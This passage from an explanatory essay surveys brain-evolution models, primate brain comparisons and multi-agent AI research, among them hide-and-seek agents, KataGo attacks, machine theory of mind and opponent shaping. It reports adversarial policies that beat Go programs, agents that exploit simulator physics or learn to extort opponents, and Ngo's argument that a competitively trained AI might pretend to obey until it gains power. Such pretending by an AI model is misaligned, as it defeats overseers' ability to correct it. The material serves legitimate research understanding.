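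This supports the idea that lasting competition builds general intelligence, but only up to a point. The ability in the model is general in the sense that it helps with anticipating both thieves and their victims, but it might not help with forecasting rain. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012) has a similar limitation. In its simulations, complex strategies create selection for other complex strategies that can outwit them, but the only task is deciding whether to cooperate with another individual.

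*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* (2022), a defense of Alexander's model, argues that psychological arms races escape the usual limits because they depend on "software", meaning how the brain is organized, which can in principle grow more complex indefinitely. This seems too strong, and the paper also names the brain's computing power as a constraint. An AI agent's model of its rivals is literally software, but it still uses memory and computing time.

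### A model that points to the physical world

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, asked which mix of problems would produce a brain as large as a human's. In their model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. To do so, she faces nature alone or with a partner, competes alone against another individual, or competes with a partner against another pair.

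The model uses measured metabolic costs, including those of the human brain, and lets the pattern of growth evolve. The researchers tried combinations of the four kinds of problem across the full possible range and compared the resulting adult brains and bodies with those of *Homo sapiens* and five extinct relatives.

| Kind of problem | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* | Usual effect of a larger share on brain size |
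|---|---|---|
| Ecological (one individual against nature) | about 60% | increases it |
| Cooperative (partners against nature) | about 30% | decreases it |
| Competition between groups | about 10% | decreases it |
| Competition between individuals | about 0% | depends on how fast the returns to skill diminish |

Cooperation makes brains smaller in this model, because an individual can rely on a partner's skills instead of using energy to grow a larger brain of its own. The 30% share therefore doesn't mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth in human brains. In total, 90% of the problems come from nature, including those that partners face together.

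Competition between individuals can increase brain size, but it doesn't produce human brain and body sizes. When the returns to skill diminish slowly, it produces larger brains and smaller bodies than people have. If competition is even moderately frequent, growth can collapse, because energy becomes so hard to obtain from large-brained competitors that individuals do better to reproduce early than to grow a large brain.

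In Gavrilets and Vose's model, the arms race kept going, probably because males compete for mates, and cleverer rivals don't reduce the number of mates available. In the energy model, cleverer rivals make it harder for everyone to get the energy that brains need. An arms race can plausibly continue for much longer if it doesn't use up the resources that support it.

Human-sized brains also evolved in the model only when young individuals kept benefiting from learning as they became more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since people can go on learning from what others already know. So other people are important even in this ecological account, though more as teachers than as rivals.

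The researchers call their analysis an illustrative starting point. It represents social life only as pooling skills to obtain energy or using them to compete for it. It leaves out managing relationships and manipulating information, which supporters of the social hypothesis regard as the difficult part.

A later study, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), followed the evolution of the model's population over time and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species, including *Homo sapiens*. In the human case, adult brain size grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. Selection favored more ovarian follicles, which determine fertility in the model, but never directly favored a larger brain. Brain size increased because it was genetically correlated with having more follicles later in life. A challenging ecology, possibly together with culture,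 created that correlation.

Part of this result follows from the set-up, since fertility depends only on follicles and survival is constant. Still, an ability could also grow in training because it develops together with whatever earns the reward, so a developer who never rewards social modeling directly can't assume it will stay weak.

### Comparisons between living species

Models like these depend heavily on their assumptions, so it helps to look at real animals. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared brain size in 83 species of primates and 85 species of carnivores, allowing for shared ancestry. They scored each explanation using BIC, which penalizes extra variables. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring explanation.

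The best purely social explanation of whole-brain size in primates scored −184.2, and the best purely ecological one scored −190.8. The best explanation overall combined group size with breadth of diet and life-cycle features such as gestation length. Social life therefore seems to matter in primates, though less consistently than diet. In carnivores, Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social explanation.

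*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) found a more even balance between foraging and social demands in 16 primate species. Species with larger brains tended to travel farther each day, which reflects foraging demands, and to live in denser populations, which reflects social demands. On a common scale, the effects on whole-brain size were 0.42 for travel and 0.35 for density. For the frontal pole, a region involved in thinking about one's own thinking, they were 0.36 and 0.38. With so few species, the social effect is fragile. Leaving out any one of four particular species made the effect of density on whole-brain size statistically insignificant.

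Supporters of the social hypothesis object that many such studies measure the wrong thing. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argue that cognition depends on how much processing capacity a species has. Studies that adjust for body size instead measure whether a species' brain is larger than expected for its body, which is a better indicator of the resources needed to grow the brain than of its processing capacity.

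In a review of 44 studies of primate brains, social measures were linked to the neocortex ratio (the size of the brain's outer layer relative to the rest) in 6 of 6 cases, but to brain size adjusted for body size in only 7 of 15. Diet and life cycle were linked mainly to adjusted brain size. The review may overstate the links, because researchers don't always report results that show no effect.

This objection applies to the whole-brain results of Chambers and colleagues, who adjusted for body mass. It doesn't explain their result for the neocortex in primates, where the best model included diet and home range but no social measure. Shultz and Dunbar, by contrast, found that group size helps predict neocortex size.

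Shultz and Dunbar found that, across 68 groups of related primate species, tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food tended to occur together with deception, coalitions and learning from others. A single factor covering these behaviors explained 52% of the variation. If social skill usually came at the expense of physical skill, we should expect the opposite pattern. The comparison can't rule out that social skill displaces physical skill within a single species, though, because it doesn't follow any species as social pressure increases.

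Shultz and Dunbar conclude that primate cognition is largely general-purpose, and that social life probably first drove its evolution. Stable groups appeared early in primate evolution, whereas tool use is more recent and occurs in only a few lineages. This order fits their view but doesn't prove it.

Correlations across species also don't establish which is the cause and which is the effect. Large groups may favor bigger brains, or, as González-Forero and Gardner point out, bigger brains may make larger groups possible. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (2025) adds that living among others can make the world harder to predict but also easier, because an animal can use information that others produce.

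### How far the analogy extends to AI

Memory and computing power are the nearest counterpart in AI to the energy that a brain uses. In González-Forero's model, a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Larger AI models likewise cost more to run, and displacement requires some such limit on what an agent can learn. But an animal has to obtain the energy for its brain itself, whereas a developer can pay for a larger trading agent with investors' money. An arms race between AI agents could therefore continue past the point where the animals' race would have collapsed. The biological models are a better guide to what happens within a single training run on a fixed budget.

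Genes pass on a capacity to learn, but each animal has to learn its strategies from scratch, whereas developers can copy a trained model with everything it has learned and continue training from there. A language model also begins any training against rivals with some ability to learn and a large stock of human strategies, so the dormant phase that Gavrilets and Vose describe would probably be short or absent. The thousands of generations in their simulation are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI agents might change.

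Mating success corresponds to reward during training and, after release, to how many copies of an agent people choose to run. The analogy works best for self-play in zero-sum games, where an agent can gain only by beating others. In other settings, a developer can reward accurate rain forecasts regardless of what rivals do, and can keep rewarding them after the agent has learned to beat its rivals, which nobody could do for early humans. Developers also don't have to put every skill in one system, as evolution largely did. They could train a separate weather model and give its forecasts to a trading agent, which could then specialize in modeling its rivals.

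Humphrey's first premise probably fits AI least well. Copying was good enough for termite fishing, but an AI trader that forecasts rainfall better than its rivals can keep profiting from further improvements as long as its forecasts are imperfect. If ecological dominance has a parallel in AI, it should therefore appear first where the physical side of the task is easy and every agent has mastered it. Many of the simulated worlds where agents train by setting each other ever harder problems fit this description.

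## What agents learn when they compete in simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers can start with agents that know nothing, let them compete for millions of games and test them along the way. They can then change the simulated world and repeat the experiment. This lets them test more directly than biologists can whether competition builds physical skill or crowds it out.

### How rivals set each other problems

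*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical player alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

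Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another as they adapt. They define a challenge as a change in how well an agent's current policy does compared with other policies. The grain trader faces one when its rivals also start to buy ahead of dry spells. Following the reward then leads it to new behavior, even if it never experiments on purpose, because its rivals have changed what earns reward.

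Each agent has to learn which strategy to choose and how to carry it out. Leibo and colleagues call the first a strategic choice and the second an implementation policy, which is a sequence of elementary actions. In hide-and-seek, hiding behind a barricade is a strategic choice, and carrying it out means walking to a box, gripping it and pushing it into a doorway before the seeker arrives. A rival's new strategy can force an agent to learn physical skills it previously had no reason to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every strategy is equally easy to carry out, so a player can gain an edge only by predicting its opponent.

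An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies without producing new ones. Players of rock-paper-scissors can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back forever, and agents that forget how to beat an old strategy may have to relearn how when it returns. Developers therefore usually train agents against many earlier versions as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles through an unusually long cultural memory.

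### Hide-and-seek

The main example of competition producing physical skill comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders played against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

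Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders gained 1 point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area. They received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

At first, seekers chased hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make forts. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Within another 10 million games, hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.

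The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort, a tactic the researchers called surfing. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

Surfing works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker that grips the box beneath it takes the box with it. Some hiders also fled the play area behind boxes, and other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. All this counts as physical modeling, since the agents learned how objects respond to their actions, but some of what they learned is false outside the simulator.

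To find out what else the agents could do, Baker and colleagues gave them five tests without opponents. For comparison, they gave the same tests to agents with no earlier training and to agents that had been rewarded for reaching states they had rarely visited, a common way to encourage exploration.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | slightly worse than the exploring agents |
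| Lock and return | find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | slightly better than both other groups |
| Construction from blueprint | place boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter construction | build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

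Surprisingly, agents that had built forts in millions of games had no head start in building a shelter when there was no seeker. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. They also reset the last layer of each network before the tests, which may have erased some of the skill.

They then tested agents from each of the six stages of the race. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and finding the way back, which suggests that their memory had improved. Agents from all stages did about equally well in the two building tests, even those from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools. First-stage agents did much better at counting objects than agents from any later stage.

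Agents became worse at counting hidden objects as the race went on. Social modeling may have displaced this skill, but the agents were largely learning to use boxes and ramps at the time, so another physical skill may have displaced it instead. Baker and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents whose opponents never adapted, or measure how well agents predicted each other. The experiment shows that competition can produce physical skill, but we can't tell from it whether social modeling grew faster.

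### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) looked more closely at what competing agents know about each other. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, they trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two each try to carry the flag from the other team's base back to their own, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Each agent saw only the pixels on its screen and the points it scored, and the map varied from game to game. After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players.

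Jaderberg and colleagues then looked for 40 facts about the game in the agents' internal activity, such as whether an agent had recently seen its teammate. They asked about each fact at five points in time, from the recent past to the near future, for a total of 200 questions. They fitted a simple statistical model for each question and counted the agent as knowing the answer if the model could predict it accurately from that activity. The model for whether both flags were lying loose scored 91%, where 50% is chance. For an agent that had trained only against copies of itself, the score was 70%. One artificial neuron in the main agent tracked whether its teammate held the opponents' flag, and another tracked whether an opponent held the flag of the agent's team.

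Agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and their teammate's situation. Each agent's internal rewards, which evolved during training, also shifted toward opponents. Over time, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled, while the reward for picking up the flag fell.

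Agents also learned the map. Late in training, they mostly recalled the entrances to the two bases, presumably to find their way faster. Both kinds of knowledge grew, and some of the social knowledge came later. But the questions were about where other players were and what they carried, which is much easier to know than what they believed or planned.

One test comes close to comparing two copies of the grain trader. In fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents, two agents collect flags together. Agents trained only on fetch scored an average of 44 flags per match. Agents trained only on Capture the Flag scored 37, or 84% as many, although they had never practiced fetch. Scripted bots scored 14. Training against opponents therefore gave the agents most of the navigation skill they could have learned without them. The seven-flag gap may reflect effort spent on opponents, or it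 may only reflect the fetch-trained agents' practice at the exact task.

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to find a way to beat a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, the testers could win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, knowing the agents' habits helped much less, and the testers won only 25% of the time.

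### Beating a Go program without playing Go well

A very narrow skill can be enough to beat an opponent that never changes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and is far better than any human.

The researchers trained new agents, called adversaries, only against frozen copies of KataGo. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

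After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

The researchers let the adversaries consult KataGo's neural network while planning their moves, so the adversaries did not have to learn to predict KataGo. Better predictions helped them win much more often. When KataGo looked ahead a little, the first adversary won 15% of games if it predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, and 88% if it also simulated how KataGo looked ahead.

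These results show that an agent with an accurate model of one fixed opponent can win at Go without learning much else. They don't show that modeling an opponent displaces other skills, since the adversaries started from scratch and never played well. Go is also a formal task, so the results don't directly concern physical skill.

KataGo's flaws would matter less if training could fix them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had used, it beat the program in 92% of games.

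Next, the researchers ran a nine-round arms race in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. Each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already met, but a newly trained adversary still won 81% of games against the final version, using less than 5% as much computing power. The defense worked better when KataGo searched eight times as much before each move, and this adversary then won only 4% of games. The third defense was a different type of neural network, and an adversary trained against it won 78% of games.

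Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. Human novices can easily learn to defend against it, but even after a long series of challenges, the program had learned to stop only particular variations, not the general rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program may explore less when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

### When winning depends on the environment

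Competition may build physical skill to the extent that winning depends on the environment, which would explain much of the difference between these cases. Some of the best evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, who varied the world while keeping the game the same. With randomly placed walls, agents went through all six stages, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, they went through only four stages, or two if each team also had a single agent. In most of the two-stage settings, hiders simply ran away and used boxes as moving shields. Part of the effect may be that walls make forts easier to build, since a hider needs fewer boxes if a wall forms one side.

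A skill also has to be easy enough to learn. In another version, hiders could eat food while out of sight, and new food kept appearing at different places in a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the play area, hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, although a larger fort would have let them eat as well.

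Controlling the opponent can be easier than mastering the environment. In a third version, seekers tried to collect food and hiders tried to stop them. While the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead. Trapping the seekers still took physical skill, but less than the researchers had hoped to see.

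Real machines are a tougher test, because a trick such as surfing would fail outside the simulator. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. The drones learned to fly fast and block their opponents, although neither behavior earned points directly.

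The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards it for progress toward the next gate. The drones that raced each other did better, especially when obstacles on the track forced them to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it. Their skills also carried over more reliably to real drones.

Having a rival was only part of the reason for the better results, because the researchers had also changed the reward. Drones that raced a rival but earned points for progress and overtaking did worse than drones that earned points mainly for being ahead, again especially when there were obstacles. So competition seems to help most when the reward lets agents work out for themselves how to get through the environment.

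Agents that already know a lot about the physical world may need very little competition before they use that knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a new version of hide-and-seek in which agents built on pretrained models write down lessons after each round for later agents to use and improve. The agents began using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games. They presumably knew what a ramp is for from their earlier training, so the game mostly brought out physical knowledge they already had. The written lessons also give them something like the cultural memory that Leibo and colleagues credit for human progress.

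Researchers could separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of the world by keeping the world fixed and varying only how much agents gain by competing. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) offers a test bed where they can change the rewards for competition and cooperation and see how agents learn to make, use and share tools.

If the condition is right, a developer who wants a grain trader to understand the weather should train it on many seasons as well as against many rivals. In a simulator that replays the same harvest, the trader could study its rivals' habits instead of the weather, as the game testers did.

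### Theories of physics, coalitions and deception

In *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo expects this kind of training to produce much more than better tool use. He imagines agents competing for virtual food in a rich simulated world. To gather more food, they might develop theories of the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions.

These skills would come from the way the agents interact, not from a reward that directly encourages them. Ngo predicts that researchers will choose rewards that matter little in themselves, because such rewards can still lead to advanced competition and cooperation. A little more training could then direct the agents' general skills toward useful work, much as people need only a few years to learn jobs that did not exist when their brains evolved.

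Hide-and-seek supports part of this, because the agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for it. It gives less support to the idea that agents will form theories of physics. An agent with a general theory of how boxes move should have had a head start at building a shelter, and these agents didn't. The agents also couldn't form coalitions, because the researchers fixed the teams in advance. Agents might well learn more in a richer world, but only if they needed these skills to win.

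Ngo thinks the same process could produce dangerous traits. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, from 2021, suggests that competition among humans drove much of the development of deception, manipulation and the desire for power. If so, AI systems trained only to answer questions might be safer than systems trained against each other. Ngo presents these as claims worth investigating and does not endorse all of them as stated.

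Ngo also worries that motives from a long period of competition would survive later training. Suppose an agent has learned to amass resources, and its developers then train it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could give up its old goal, or it could pretend to obey until it had more power. Ngo considers pretending more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas giving up the goal means removing something that training had rewarded many times.

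One reader replied that honesty also arose among competing humans, so it is unclear whether an AI that answers questions for human approval would be more or less deceptive than one that trains among other agents. Another objected that honesty evolved because groups benefited from ways to make promises binding or to punish lies. An AI that trains without other agents, among humans who don't adapt to it, faces no such pressure to be honest. Agents that train together might face it, but the conditions for cooperation seem fragile. The first reader also wondered whether such agents would be honest only with other AIs.

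Whether competing agents learn to be honest probably depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an honest message that helps the listener must hurt the speaker, so training will not favor honesty. Teammates can gain from honesty, and so can rivals who expect to deal with each other again and have goals besides beating each other. The agents in hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag are weak evidence either way, because they had no language in which to lie or make promises, unlike language models that train by self-play.

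## How agents predict and influence an opponent

The Capture the Flag tests did not measure how well agents predicted what other players believed or planned. Games without maps or objects isolate this kind of prediction because the opponent is the only thing to predict.

### Matching pennies, one level at a time

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. An opponent can't outguess a player that chooses at random with equal probability (the equilibrium strategy), but that player can't win on average either. To do better, a player has to find a pattern in its opponent's choices.

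A level-0 player counts its opponent's past choices and expects the most common one. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes its opponent is at level 1.

Suppose a level-1 mismatcher has so far played heads twice and tails once. The table shows its next four rounds against two possible matchers. When the mismatcher's past choices are tied, a level-0 matcher expects heads, and the higher-level players know this.

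| Round | Mismatcher's past choices | Level-0 matcher plays | Level-1 mismatcher plays | Level-2 matcher plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 heads, 1 tails | heads | tails | tails |
| 2 | 2 heads, 2 tails | heads | tails | tails |
| 3 | 2 heads, 3 tails | tails | heads | heads |
| 4 | 3 heads, 3 tails | heads | tails | tails |

In round 1, the level-0 matcher expects heads and plays heads. The mismatcher predicts this, so it plays tails and wins. It wins the other three rounds in the same way. Its choices stay close to half heads and half tails, so a matcher that only counts them can't discover why it keeps losing.

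The mismatcher makes the same choices against the level-2 matcher, because those choices depend only on its own past moves. The level-2 matcher can follow this reasoning, so it wins all four rounds.

The mismatcher gets evidence of its mistake every time, because its opponent does the opposite of what it expects. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) give simulated players a way to use such evidence. Each player has a confidence c in its level-1 predictions and goes back to counting if it loses that confidence. After a wrong prediction, c drops to (1−λ)c, and after a correct one it rises to λ + (1−λ)c, where λ is the player's learning speed. With λ = 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.36 after one mistake and 0.14 after two.

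Players need such a method because a deeper model helps only if it fits the opponent. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) note that when players reason to a limited depth, each has to estimate the other's depth to respond optimally.

### Beliefs about the world and about the other agent

Outside such games, agents must also predict things that are not agents. The standard framework for a single agent that sees only part of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. The agent can represent other agents only as noise, so it can't learn during play how a particular opponent behaves.

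*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to interactive POMDPs. The agent has beliefs about interactive states, IS = S × M, where S is the set of physical states and M is the set of possible models of the other agent. A model can be as simple as a count of past actions, or it can include the other agent's preferences and beliefs. For the grain trader, one interactive state might be "a drought is coming and the rival knows it", and another "a drought is coming and the rival doesn't know". Because the beliefs are about combinations, evidence about one part can change the agent's view of the other, as when the rival suddenly buys wheat and the trader concludes that a drought is more likely.

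Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. A player gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. A player can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, there is about a 97% chance that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, and opening the right-hand door gains 6.7 points on average.

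In the two-player version, the tiger and the prize are randomly placed again whenever either player opens a door. If the other player opened one between the two growls, only the second growl is evidence of where the tiger is now. The probability that it is behind the left-hand door then falls to 85%, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 points on average. A player therefore has to estimate whether the other has opened a door, which depends on what the other has heard. The player needs this social modeling to work out where the tiger is, so here it doesn't compete with physical modeling.

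The computation needed grows quickly when an agent's model of its opponent includes the opponent's model of the agent. In this framework, a level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers at most k models at each level, solving the problem at level l takes roughly as much computation as solving k^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. With unlimited levels, no computer can find the exact solution, because each agent would have to model the other modeling it, without end.

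*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to handle nested beliefs by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level. However, this doesn't reduce the number of possible policies that an agent has to consider.

### Learning a model of others from observation

An agent can avoid much of this calculation by learning from experience how others tend to behave. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to do this. ToMnet only observes other agents as they move around gridworlds (simple worlds made of squares, walls and objects) and predicts what they will do.

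For each new agent, ToMnet receives recordings of the agent's past episodes and of the current episode so far. The recordings show the whole gridworld and every move, but not the agent's rewards or policy. One part of the network uses the past episodes to summarize the agent's character. Another combines this summary with the current episode to estimate the agent's mental state. A third uses the summary and the estimate to predict the agent's next move, the objects it will take, and where it will go. Training adjusts all three parts together to make the predictions more accurate.

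ToMnet trains on many agents, so it learns what they have in common as well as how to tell them apart. In the first experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. If nearly every agent in the population has one favorite move, an ideal predictor that sees an agent step left once would give a 96% probability that its next step will also be to the left. In a population of more random agents, that probability would be only 25%, compared with 20% before any observation. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal predictor's.

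In later experiments, the agents could see only part of the gridworld, so an agent may head for an object's old location after the object has moved, as Sally does when she looks in the basket. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet passed tests of this kind although they had not given it the idea that agents have beliefs. In a separate experiment, they trained it to predict the agents' beliefs directly.

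A replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) casts doubt on what the network had learned. The replicated network also predicted movements accurately, but seemed to do so by recognizing patterns from its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that researchers had never formally defined the ability they were trying to build. For winning games, whether a network represents beliefs or only recognizes patterns matters mainly when an opponent behaves unlike the agents in the training data, because otherwise a network that has memorized typical mistakes may predict just as well.

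Newer systems use such predictions to choose their actions. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict its partner's reasoning as ten vectors (lists of numbers) before choosing its own move. Training rewarded only how closely the prediction matched the partner's actual reasoning, not success at the task. The model's average score in a cooperative cooking game still rose from 94.7 to 106.7. A model that could read its partner's real plans scored 117.7, so prediction gave about half the benefit of perfect knowledge. In a competitive code-breaking game, prediction raised the model's win rate as the interceptor from 87.4% to 93.5%.

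### Influencing what an opponent learns

An agent that keeps meeting the same opponent can influence it as well as predict it. If the opponent is still learning, the agent's actions affect what the opponent learns. A grain trader could, for example, punish rivals that undercut its prices until they learn to stop.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built this idea into a training method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy parameters θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the opponent's parameters θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step that an ordinary learner in the opponent's position would take next. That step depends partly on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. With ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, the update is

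θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are the step sizes of the agent and the opponent. Without the last term, this is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the opponent's learning.

Suppose, for example, that each policy has a single parameter, and the agent's sets how often it returns favors. Each unit increase directly lowers the agent's score by 1 point, so an ordinary learner returns favors less and less. But each unit also raises the opponent's incentive to cooperate by 0.5, and each unit of the opponent's cooperation adds 3 points to the agent's score. If η = 1, the last term adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points, more than the 1 point lost, so the agent learns to return favors. If the opponent learns half as fast (η = 0.5), the term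 adds only 0.75 points, and the agent doesn't learn to return them.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players receive −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The LOLA agents' play fit this strategy 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners.

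In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents learned to play unpredictably, choosing heads and tails with equal probability, while ordinary learners kept adopting predictable strategies. Foerster and colleagues suggest this is because a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a bias in its opponent's play will make the agent itself easier to exploit after the opponent's next learning step.

These agents could read each other's parameters, which real competitors usually can't. In one game, two agents collect colored coins. Each agent has its own color and is penalized when the other takes a coin of that color. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked coins of their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behavior.

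LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, even when it is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. *LOQA* (2024) describes COLA as one of several attempts to fix LOLA, along with a version that blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

More recent methods don't need to calculate the opponent's learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of a small language model. One learned after each 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, learned only after five episodes. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for how its actions changed the opponent's later play. The shaper learned to steer the opponent into exploitable behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and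 chicken, and toward cooperation in games where both could gain.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents played half of their games against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They weren't told which was which, so during each 100-round game they had to work out who their opponent was and adapt.

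An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, because an opponent can teach it to cooperate while giving little in return. Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen adaptive one, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. Agents that knew from the start who they were facing, or that never met the fixed strategies, ended up defecting.

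This is fairly strong evidence that agents can learn to model other agents without anyone asking them to. A varied and unlabeled set of opponents was enough to produce this, and a trader in an open market faces much the same situation.

### How much each further level pays

De Weerd and colleagues used simulated players to measure how much a player gains by reasoning one level deeper than its opponent. Their games included rock-paper-scissors and Limited Bidding. In Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses one per round, and the higher token wins the round. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie.

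| Players | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 against level 0 | level 1 wins almost every round if both learn fast | level 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Level 2 against level 1 | slightly smaller advantage | average score 0.13 lower than in the row above |
| Level 3 against level 2 | small advantage; above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns | barely any advantage; above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
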